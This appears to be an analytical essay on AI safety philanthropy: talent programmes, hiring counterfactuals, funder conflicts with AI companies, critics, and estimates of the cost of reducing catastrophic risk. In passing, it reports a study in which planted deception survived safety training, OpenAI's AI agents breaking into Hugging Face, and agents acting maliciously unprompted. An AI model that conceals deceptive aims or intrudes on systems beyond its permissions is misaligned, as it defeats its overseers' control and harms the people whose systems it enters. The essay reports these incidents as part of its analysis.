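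Another MATS survey, from 2025, asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Respondents most often mentioned better research skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Better skills add to what the field can do. A stronger CV may only help one applicant beat another to the same job, although it can also help employers find good people faster. Alumni chose whether to answer, and successful ones were probably more likely to.

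Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked what 17 training programmes publish about their results. None compares its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two give the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one publishes a full cost per outcome. By her count, at least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

The published figures are hard to interpret. BlueDot Impact, for example, says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters found neither a definition of such a role nor the number of graduates the percentage is based on. A quarter of the 10,000 people BlueDot says it has trained would be 2,500, which is about as many as work full-time on making AI go well, according to an estimate in an October interview BlueDot published. BlueDot must therefore be using a broad definition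 or applying the 25% to a smaller group.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the people a programme only just accepted with those it only just rejected. The two groups should be about equally able, so the programme probably caused any large difference in their careers 18 months later. The programmes already have the application scores, and LinkedIn shows where most people ended up. Single cohorts are small, so several programmes would need to pool their data.

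Ryan Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail but never published the results. He also said that MATS mainly tries to get people into the field sooner. In an alumni survey, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Apollo's founder credits MATS with Apollo's existence. If one such organisation would not exist without MATS, it could be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements, and a comparison of borderline applicants could easily miss it.

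The cost of a career change is just as uncertain. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* page reports $5.3 million in 84 grants to people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity, or about $63,000 per attempt. If half the recipients succeed, and half of those would have managed it without the grant (both invented figures), each additional worker costs about $250,000. For comparison, a summer 2026 place at MATS came with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing power, not counting housing, travel and staff.

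### What a hire adds

Thomas-Walters assesses a training programme's counterfactual impact by asking whether the person would have found the job anyway and whether the employer could have hired someone equally good. If the answer to either is yes, the programme has mostly changed who does which job.

For someone considering a job, we can write the calculation as:

gain = own work in the job − next-best candidate's work in it + what that candidate does instead − own work elsewhere

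All the numbers below are invented, and 100 is what the person hired achieves in a year.

| | Popular junior post | Hard-to-fill post, hire from within AI safety | Hard-to-fill post, hire from another industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own work in the job | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Next-best candidate's work in the job | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| What that candidate does instead | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Own work elsewhere | 10 | 60 | 10 |
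| **Gain to AI safety** | **25** | **40** | **90** |

The junior employee does excellent work, but most of it would have happened anyway. The hard-to-fill post would otherwise stay empty, so nothing is subtracted for the work of a next-best candidate. An experienced manager who comes from another industry adds more than twice as much as one who leaves a useful AI safety job to fill the same post. Muehlhauser claims that a lost hire usually means one fewer grantmaker, which would put his vacancies in one of the last two columns.

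Another way to value a hire is to ask the employer how large a donation would make up for losing that person. An organisation with ample funds and no other candidate would name an enormous sum, because more money couldn't replace the person, while one with little cash and a good runner-up would name a small sum. The sum therefore depends on the employer's situation as well as the employee's ability, so an individual applicant can learn very little from an average over the whole field.

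### Do rejected applicants disprove the shortage?

Many people who have applied for these jobs don't believe there is a shortage. One commenter quoted what they said was a rejection email for the roles Muehlhauser advertised, and it put the number of applications at more than 1,500. Coefficient Giving had earlier extended the deadline because it had too few applications. Its careers page listed no open roles by 15 October, according to Manifund, although people could still register their interest.

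*New talent is coming to AI safety* found the same puzzle across the field in interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter it and seven people involved in hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, yet some organisations leave posts empty for months. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so people with frustrating experiences may well be overrepresented.

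The number of applicants isn't good evidence either way, because an employer could receive 670 applications and still have nobody suitable. One person can apply for 30 jobs, and AI makes it easy to produce a CV that matches any advertisement. One recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs, and another organisation found that people with impressive records did surprisingly badly on real tasks.

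But some employers do have suitable candidates. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to advance. Suppose, for illustration, that only a quarter of those 20 could do the job well. That employer would still have five good people for one post. Employers also can't reliably tell similar candidates apart. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers. The senior researcher had first rated the two who turned out strongest "somewhat above average" and "below average".

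The rejections also suggest that Muehlhauser's figures may overstate the value of an additional grantmaker. Suppose the best rejected candidate would move $20 million in a year and a stronger one would move $30 million. If the alternative is an empty post, Coefficient Giving should hire the weaker candidate unless the burden of supervising that person or correcting bad grants would outweigh the good the extra money does. Muehlhauser says managers' time is scarce and valuable. That could justify the rejections, but it also makes each additional grantmaker worth less than the amount of money moved suggests, because each one takes up some of a manager's time. Hazell thinks Coefficient Giving has probably also hired too slowly.

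The rejected applicants show that AI safety doesn't lack willing and able beginners. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research programmes alone will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than McAleese's count of everyone working in the field in 2025. The field could still be short of founders, mentors and managers, because few of the applicants have the experience those roles need.

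### Working or donating

Whether someone would do more good by taking a job in AI safety or by earning more elsewhere and donating depends partly on the particular post. In the invented example above, taking the popular junior post added 25 units. Suppose the same person instead earned more elsewhere and gave the employer $200,000 a year, enough to create a second post. If somebody as good as the runner-up filled it, they would achieve 80 units there instead of 15 elsewhere, so the donation would add 65. At that rate, giving about $77,000 a year would do as much good as taking the junior post.

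The comparison is very different for a post that would otherwise stay empty. A suitable worker from another industry then adds 90, while a donation adds little if the employer already has the money and can't find anyone to hire. Applicants can ask the employer what will happen if they decline. They have a strong reason to accept if the post would stay empty, but should consider donating or looking for a different job if the employer would hire someone nearly as good.

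Experienced people should consider work that lets others do more. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* recommends training, mentoring and managing even to people well suited to other AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours says it has seen several people leave promising research or policy careers and do more good this way. Hazell thinks grantmaking is underrated too, but that most people in the field should keep doing direct work such as research and policy.

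People who can't fill one of the scarce roles can still do a lot of good by donating, especially to organisations that want funders besides Coefficient Giving. Donors who can assess such an organisation themselves don't take up a grantmaker's time.

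## The case that more AI safety work adds little or does harm

A grant can pay for good research and still achieve nothing if an AI company would have done the same research anyway. It can also do harm if it helps companies build dangerous systems sooner or makes those companies look safer than they are. Some critics think people in AI safety exaggerate the danger. If those critics are right, the field already has too much money.

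### Work that companies would pay for anyway

AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models reliable and obedient, because customers don't want a coding assistant that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files. The companies also have far more money than any foundation. If a foundation gave $1 million for research on following instructions, and companies responded by spending $800,000 less on it (invented figures), the grant would add only $200,000 of research, and any progress would cost five times what it seemed to. If the companies spent the savings on making models more powerful, the grant might do more for capabilities than for safety.

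Training grants can have the same effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors' grants over the past decade created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. If a company would have found and trained those people itself, the grants only saved it money.

Commercial motives are much weaker for some other kinds of work. The table gives a rough judgement of how far they reach.

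| Kind of work | Why a company might pay for it | What it would probably neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions and make fewer errors | Customers notice the difference | Very little |
| Blocking dangerous requests | Lawsuits and bad publicity | Rare but catastrophic misuse |
| Preventing theft of models | The models are worth a lot of money | Defences against the best-equipped governments |
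| Detecting models that hide their aims | Failures could reach customers | Problems that only much more capable models would have |
| Independent tests and investigations | They reassure customers and regulators | Tests that could delay a release |
| Rules for the whole industry | They restrain rivals too | Rules that would cost the company its lead |

One reply is that developers have every reason to prevent extinction because it would kill them too. But companies bear only part of the risk they create, and cautious companies lose ground to competitors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm, but that rivals would overtake any company that did so alone and its investors would remove its chief executive.

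The market doesn't seem to require safety tests, either. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety testing in the model's documentation. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private, and the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But v3.2 nearly matched the best American models, and anyone could download it and remove its safeguards.

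Donors should be wary of paying for safety research that would improve next year's products, because AI companies have reason to fund it themselves. Such research can still help if the results are public and smaller companies use them. This objection applies much less to independent testing and policy work, which companies have little reason to fund and sometimes have reason to resist.

### Safety methods that also make better products

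The best-known case of safety work that may have sped up AI is training from human feedback. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explains that workers judge a model's answers, and developers use those judgements to build a second model that predicts what people prefer, then use its predictions to train the first. Safety researchers helped develop the method as an early step towards alignment. It also helped OpenAI turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a rush of investment in AI.

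Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, defended it in early 2023. He argued that researchers needed a basic technique in place before they could study harder alignment problems. He also thought that without it, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden jump in its abilities. Others in the field replied that they had lost valuable time because of ChatGPT. Christiano was judging his own work, and nobody has measured how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of it.

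The benefit is uncertain too. In 2023 Vox described an Anthropic team building a deliberately deceptive model to see whether this training would remove the deception. The next year, Anthropic researchers reported that deception planted in a model could survive the training.

Companies would probably have found a method like this before long, because they had strong commercial reasons to look for one. Safety researchers therefore deserve less blame for speeding up AI, but also less credit for making chatbots better behaved.

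A $1 million AI safety grant would cancel itself out if it brought dangerous AI forward by about five hours. Philanthropic spending on AI safety is expected to be $1.85 billion this year, so $1 million pays for a little under five hours of the field's philanthropic work, and the field would lose about that much work if dangerous AI arrived five hours sooner. If companies spend an illustrative $300 billion a year on more powerful AI, $1 million pays for less than two minutes of that effort. To cancel itself out, the grant would therefore have to speed up AI about 160 times as much as the same sum spent by a company.

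The true threshold is lower, because an earlier arrival would also give governments less time to prepare. Most safety research is probably still well below it. The exceptions would be rare techniques that make AI much easier to sell, as training from human feedback may have done.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million in 2017. The foundation wanted influence as well as research, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, joined OpenAI's board. According to Forbes India, neither the foundation nor its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, own a stake in OpenAI.

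Critics say the grant strengthened OpenAI, which went on to lead the race to build and sell powerful AI. The money probably made little lasting difference, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company two years later. The approval of a major safety funder may have mattered more, especially to recruits who were worried about AI.

The influence doesn't seem to have lasted. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but he returned within days after staff and investors revolted.

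Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published an assessment of what the grant achieved, and no outside assessment has settled whether it did more good than harm. A seat on that board could have been worth $30 million even if it had only a small chance of preventing a disaster, so the outcome alone doesn't prove the decision was bad. But the public record better supports the view that the foundation overpaid for influence than the view that its money greatly sped up AI.

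Coefficient Giving now pays for outside scrutiny of OpenAI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it funds Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in this year after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### When safety work makes a company look safe

Safety work can also help a company by improving its reputation. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI risk, accuses Anthropic of "tractability washing", meaning that by working on safety while building AI, the company makes the problem look manageable and so makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. A related charge is that Anthropic's warnings are a commercial tactic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replies that the company's leaders aren't faking their concern. Shapira agrees that the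 staff are worried, but his objection doesn't depend on their motives, because a company can reassure people just as effectively when its concern is sincere.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories accused it of using its reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while backing away from earlier promises. In February, for example, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if safety measures were inadequate. Some signatories want faster AI progress, while others want it slowed. Their accusation concerns the company's conduct. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that it is not a technical test of the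 company's models.

This is mainly a reason for donors to be cautious about work that a company controls or can advertise. An outside group that is free to publish bad results can damage a company's reputation as easily as improve it. Before funding an outside group, a donor can ask whether it has ever published findings that a company disliked, and whether the company could have blocked their publication.

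### Funders with ties to AI companies

The Center for AI Safety also argues, in its 24 November newsletter *AISN #86*, that money has made the field reluctant to criticise Anthropic, because organisations and researchers fear losing future grants or jobs. It expects the problem to grow, since Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares and the stock market listing will let them give far more.

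CAIS exaggerates when it calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the field's only funder. Manifund's table of thirteen funders includes neither Anthropic nor any of its founders. The largest donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, made their fortune from Facebook.

But the largest donors have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied 78% of the 2025 total in Manifund's table and account for 57% of the 2026 forecast. Adding the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, raises the 2026 share to 71%. Most of the field's money therefore comes through funders with a past or present financial link to a leading AI company, and the field's budgets increasingly depend on what those companies are worth.

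The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn as the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, and reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI has issued downgrades, so its ratings aren't simply favours to the companies. The article objects that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest, which is a fair complaint whatever the ratings are.

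Some donors have tried to reduce these conflicts. In early 2025, Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a nonprofit vehicle so that any gains would go to charity. Manifund reports that on 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced its policy of donating its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default.

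The policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves two others. First, Coefficient Giving also supports the malaria charity with ordinary grants. If the shares did well and it cut those grants by the same amount, it would have more to spend elsewhere, so it would still gain from the companies' success. Second, the policy doesn't change the interests of outside donors. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and predicts that it will become one of the main channels for the new wealth. A group that hopes for some of that money could hesitate to criticise Anthropic even if Coefficient Giving owned no shares.

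Nobody knows how much criticism the field holds back. CAIS's campaign shows that an established group can attack Anthropic in public, but groups that keep quiet leave no record of doing so. The conflict of interest matters most for organisations that judge companies or try to influence the law, and much less for a mathematician working on alignment theory. It also makes independent donors more valuable to those organisations, such as the Astralis Foundation, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

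### Critics who think the field is overfunded

Other critics think the danger is exaggerated. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture, has traced the money behind warnings about AI. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she counted half a billion dollars since 2014. Her total was more than $1 billion by November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and she argued that much of it came from a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

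In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a map of the field's funding that totaled nearly $3 billion. The total combines money already given with projected giving, so it can't be read as spending to date or as annual spending. It also grew from her earlier tallies partly because she added forecasts. Still, the total isn't absurd, since Manifund's own database has recorded $3.5 billion.

Weiss-Blatt's case that AI safety has too much money depends on the risk being small as well as the total funding being large. Suppose AI safety work could save a life for $1,000 if the risk of extinction were 10% (an illustrative figure). If the risk were 0.1% and the work removed the same share of it, saving a life would cost $100,000, and mosquito nets would be a much better use of the money.

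Several critics suspect that warnings of AI catastrophe serve the interests of AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that cigarette makers in the 1950s responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies talk constantly about possible future dangers. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, argues that companies use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic has paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that existing chatbots do.

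The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage their own staff from discussing extinction, which would make little sense if the warnings were a marketing campaign. That is decent evidence against a coordinated plan, although executives could still use the warnings selectively when they lobby. A warning can also be true even if it is useful to a company.

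The critics have a stronger argument when they say that nobody can measure the risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who give a probability of doom are reporting a gut feeling. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. But most AI safety work is meant to prepare for more capable systems, and Axios also describes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously without human direction. The evidence is consistent with a low estimate of the risk, but it doesn't justify confidence that the risk is negligible.

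### How a chance of harm changes the expected return

Suppose a grant has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 70% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 30 units. The table shows what happens if part of that 70% is a chance of doing harm instead. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of harm | Expected value if the harm would be as large as the good | Expected value if the harm would be three times as large |
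|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 30 |
| 5% | 25 | 15 |
| 10% | 20 | 0 |
| 20% | 10 | −30 |

If the chance of the larger harm is 10%, the grant's expected value is zero, even though it is three times as likely to help as to hurt. If the chance is 20%, the expected value is negative.

If a company would have paid for half of the successful work anyway, the grant's expected benefit falls from 30 units to 15, and a 5% chance of the larger harm is then enough to cancel it. This assumes the harm comes from something the company couldn't have bought for itself, such as a respected foundation's endorsement.

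The chance of harm varies so much between grants that one figure for the whole field would be misleading. A large grant to a company building advanced AI could plausibly do more harm than good, because the company may keep growing long after the money is spent. A study of how to catch a deceptive model has fewer ways to cause damage on that scale. A donor who puts the chance of serious harm at 10% for the company and 1% for the study could reasonably fund only the study, even if both had the same chance of success.

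## How much risk a given sum removes

The case for AI safety over other causes depends most on how much risk a dollar removes. One reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post on underfunding noticed that the summary of Jones's model left this number out. Nobody has measured it, and the estimates several people have made differ by a factor of thousands.

### From dollars to lives

The basic calculation has three inputs:

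risk removed per dollar = probability of catastrophe × relative cut in that probability ÷ cost

The relative cut is the share of the existing risk that the extra effort removes. If the risk is 10% and the effort removes a hundredth of it, the risk falls to 9.9%, a drop of 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points. The cut is an expected value, so it should account for the chance that the work fails or does harm.

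Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child’s life* puts the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's main programmes, which include malaria nets, at about $5,000. At that price, it would cost $4 billion to save 800,000 lives, the expected number lost to one basis point of extinction risk. If AI safety removes a basis point for less than that, it saves more present lives per dollar than the health programmes do.

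Two possible corrections to the $4 billion nearly cancel out. The first is to count years of life instead of lives. Extinction would kill people of every age, and *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the average person's remaining life at about 43 years. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem 2026) estimates that a small child saved from malaria gains about 58 years. Counting years lowers the break-even price to about $2.9 billion. But Hazem also argues that malaria donations lose value if advanced AI arrives soon, because the child may die in a catastrophe or AI may end malaria without the donation. Hazem guesses that a donation keeps about 74% of its value, which brings the break-even price back to about $4 billion.

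Suppose another $1.85 billion, the philanthropic total expected for 2026, doubles the effort on AI safety. In a favourable case, the risk is 10% and the doubling removes a hundredth of it, or ten basis points. Each basis point then costs $185 million, about 22 times better than break-even. In an unfavourable case, the risk is 1% and the doubling removes a thousandth of it, or a tenth of a basis point. The cost is then $18.5 billion per basis point, and AI safety does only about a fifth as much good per dollar as the health programmes. Both cases are illustrative, as are the risk reductions in this table of costs per basis point.

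| Probability of catastrophe | Doubling cuts it by 0.1% | By 1% | By 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (strong forecasters, 2022) | $49bn | $4.9bn | $970m |
| 1% | $18.5bn | $1.85bn | $370m |
| 3% (AI experts, 2022) | $6.2bn | $620m | $120m |
| 10% | $1.85bn | $185m | $37m |

Most of these prices are below $4 billion, but they are based on the assumption that one year of doubled effort is enough to achieve the cut in risk. If the effort had to stay doubled for five years, every price would be five times higher. The favourable case would cost $925 million per basis point, which is still about a quarter of the break-even price.

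The prices are also averages over the whole doubling. If returns are logarithmic, the first dollar does about 1.4 times as much good as the average dollar.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher put a 10% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% in the 2023 survey. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

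If a given sum reduces risk by a fixed proportion, doubling the initial risk estimate halves the price of removing one basis point of risk. A donor who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean estimate instead of the median, which nearly halves the price again.

I would still treat these figures loosely.

The researchers answered in December 2024, so their views are almost two years old. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. The median date for a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but for the automation of every occupation it was 2098.

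The choice of respondents matters even more. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to nearly the same question was between 40% and 60%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known individuals, from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. Some of these people mean extinction and others mean any permanent loss of control, so their estimates aren't strictly comparable.

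There is no obvious group to defer to. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety. The people who know those ideas best often entered the field because they were already worried.

Putting a survey answer into the formula raises two further problems. First, the AI Impacts question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, but the break-even price counts only deaths. If half the estimated risk were disempowerment without mass death (an illustrative share), work that reduced both equally would save half as many lives as the formula implies. Second, the probability and the relative cut are linked. Someone who puts the risk at 95% probably thinks the problem is extremely hard, and so should expect a doubling of research to remove a smaller share of the risk.

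### Published prices for a basis point

In November 2021 the researcher Linch Zhang asked members of the effective altruism community how much they would pay to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. The table shows the main figures from the discussion, *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021).

| Price per basis point | How the person reached it |
|---|---|
| $25m–$50m | Imagined taking money away from existing work in exchange for one basis point |
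| $34m–$340m | Assumed that one fund's grants did 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants, and worked backwards |
| $100m–$1bn | Zhang's own range, extrapolated from one project that people had become willing to fund |
| $154m | Guessed how much the risk would rise if the community lost $2bn of an assumed $50bn |
| $1bn | Gut feeling |
| $3.5bn | Multiplied the lives of seven billion people by $5,000 each |
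| $20bn | Used a deliberately cautious figure from Open Philanthropy, based on faster responses to new pathogens |
| $70bn or more | Added the discounted value of future lives |

These figures measure different things, which the forecaster Nuño Sempere separates in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. The $70 billion is an estimate of what removing a basis point of risk is worth. The $3.5 billion is the most a donor should pay to remove one if the alternative is saving lives through global health. Most of the lower figures are guesses at what removing one actually costs. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets should compare that cost with the $3.5 billion limit, or $4 billion at today's population, rather than the $70 billion.

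Every cost estimate in the table is below the limit, but this is weak evidence for AI safety. The $34 million to $340 million range is based on the assumption that the fund beats global health, so it can't be used to prove that, and the respondent who gave it called the method wrong. Zhang wrote in 2022 that the $100 million to $1 billion range was off the cuff and that the true cost was more likely to be higher than lower. Sempere mentions another person's unpublished estimates that were derived from Zhang's, so the estimates may agree only because people copied each other.

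Sempere also calculated price thresholds for funders. About $5.4 million per basis point of existential risk removed is a bargain, because at that price funders could eliminate existential risk with the money they had. Anything above about $3 billion per basis point is too expensive, even for a project that employed tens of millions of people for decades. Technical AI safety research falls in between, at a median of about $27 million.

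The $27 million estimate assumes that the AI safety community has removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of risk, and that this took 300 to 10,000 people three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year. The result depends heavily on how we average the simulated cases. The mean price of a basis point is $94 billion, because the price is enormous in the few cases where the research achieved almost nothing. If we average the risk removed per dollar instead, a basis point costs about $7 million. That is the right average for a donor who wants to remove the most expected risk, but it depends on the most optimistic cases.

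The work was several years old when Sempere published it, and the field has since spent much more. If the $3.5 billion of funding in Manifund's database removed between 1 and 200 basis points of risk, the range Sempere assumed, then funders have paid an average of between $17.5 million and $3.5 billion per basis point so far.

Sempere seems to have made an arithmetic mistake in one of the prices he quotes. He reports that $8 billion to $20 billion removes 0.6% of risk under the default settings in Rethink Priorities' model, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. Even if the 0.6% means 0.6 percentage points, the correct price is $133 million to $333 million per basis point, about 80 times higher.

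### What one more researcher adds

Other estimates are per researcher instead of per dollar. Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) gave alignment researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where their work could matter, then divided the benefit by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average impact, not the marginal one. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of headcount, the thousandth researcher adds about a seventh of the average.

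*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses logarithmic returns. It assumes that 350 people work in the field and that 100,000 people could remove 20 percentage points of risk. One more career then lowers the risk by 49 millionths, or about half a basis point. With the 1,100 people McAleese counted in 2025, the same formula gives about 16 millionths. The post warns that its models are "extremely naive and simple" and assume an AI risk above 20%.

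Hazem, a first-year university student deciding on a career, used a risk of 0.75% and assumed that each doubling of cumulative research cuts it by 5%. From these and other inputs, Hazem calculated that an early-career researcher does as much good as someone who gives GiveWell $5.1 million a year. Hazem called the inputs very conservative, but one of them is that about 90 billion lives are at stake, most of them in future generations. If we multiply the printed inputs but count only the eight billion people alive today, the researcher saves about 150 lives in 3.6 years. At Hazem's price of $4,000 a life, donations of about $160,000 a year would save as many over the same period.

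The 0.75% was also a mistake. Hazem attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25%. Using 25% would make the researcher's estimated impact 33 times larger. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

The table converts these models to a common unit, assuming that a doubling costs $1.85 billion.

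| Model | Basis points removed by a doubling | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | 120 | $15m |
| Hazem, with a 0.75% risk | 3.75 | $490m |
| Hazem, with a 25% risk | 125 | $15m |

Both $15 million figures come from guesses about how much research helps, so neither confirms the other. Hazem says that no one has found an empirical basis for the 5% cut.

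Commenters on Hazem's post also objected that the model leaves out harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that the hard part is making the effect of one's work positive at all. Another commenter pointed to a small AI project in Rethink Priorities' model. By default, the project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect it does have is 30% likely to be harmful, so it has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm.

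*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a still wider range. In the low case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, so each researcher saves about one life per year of work. In the middle case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%, so each saves a life every five minutes. The calculation doesn't multiply by the probability of catastrophe, so it is correct only if the cuts are in percentage points. If they are shares of a 10% risk, both results are ten times too high.

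### Counting research instead of risk

In *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), the Center for AI Safety measured how much useful research a programme produces rather than guessing how much risk it removes. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, roughly a year's work by an average research scientist on making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Work counts for more if the researcher is more capable or the topic is more relevant to AI safety, and for 20% less with each year of delay.

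| Programme | Cost | Quality-adjusted research years | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a major AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

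The scientist produces 84 units in a year because the model assumes they have ten times the average ability and work on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one. The social event scores well because it is cheap and the model assumes that it slightly shifts the later research of several hundred guests. The Center counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as a guest. One reader was surprised that a single event could make guests' research about 25% more relevant, and asked where the figure came from.

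Such models can help a funder choose between a workshop and a prize, although the rankings depend on disputed judgements about which topics matter. The Center calculated that a programme's final impact could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views of topic relevance. Mistakes are also hard to spot in models this detailed. A reader of the companion analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, went through the code and couldn't find the source of a tenfold adjustment for ability.

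A comparison with malaria nets also requires an estimate of how much research it takes to remove a basis point of risk. If it takes 10,000 quality-adjusted years (an invented figure), removing a basis point costs $59 million through the scientist and $3 million through the workshop. If it takes ten million years, it costs $59 billion and $3 billion. The models also assign no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so they can't be used to compare research with policy.

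### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a funder compares ten grants that are all equally good. Each estimate of a grant's value is unbiased on a logarithmic scale but typically wrong by a factor of ten, so some grants look much better than they are and others much worse. The funder picks the grant with the highest estimate, which is very likely to be an overestimate, a problem called the optimizer's curse. The table shows how far the highest estimate typically exceeds the grant's true value.

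| Grants compared | Typical error is a factor of 2 | Typical error is a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No bias | No bias |
| 10 | 3 times too high | 35 times too high |
| 100 | 6 times too high | 320 times too high |

In reality some grants are better than others, so the winner probably has some real advantage. How much of its apparent lead we should believe depends on how much grants truly differ:

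share of the lead to keep = true variation² ÷ (true variation² + error²)

Both quantities are standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, and the lead is measured on the same scale. If grants typically differ by a factor of three and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, we should keep about 19% of the lead. A grant that looks 35 times better than a typical one is then probably only about twice as good. Karnofsky proposed the same kind of correction for speculative programmes in general.

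The curse also affects the choice between causes. Someone who compares many causes and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimates are very uncertain, such as AI safety. An error in the probability of catastrophe makes little difference when comparing two AI safety grants, because it affects both, but it has its full effect when comparing AI safety with malaria nets.

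Early estimates for nets were also too optimistic. GiveWell (2017) reproduces a calculation in which $1,000 buys 100 nets and saves one child a year for five years, at $200 a life. The calculation omitted the share of delivered nets that people used. GiveWell's average is now $5,500 per life saved, about 27 times as high, although some of the increase may reflect changes in costs and malaria rates. If the price in the favourable AI safety case were too low by the same factor, a basis point would cost about $5 billion instead of $185 million, and the health programmes would save more present lives per dollar.

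### Can past grants replace a measurement?

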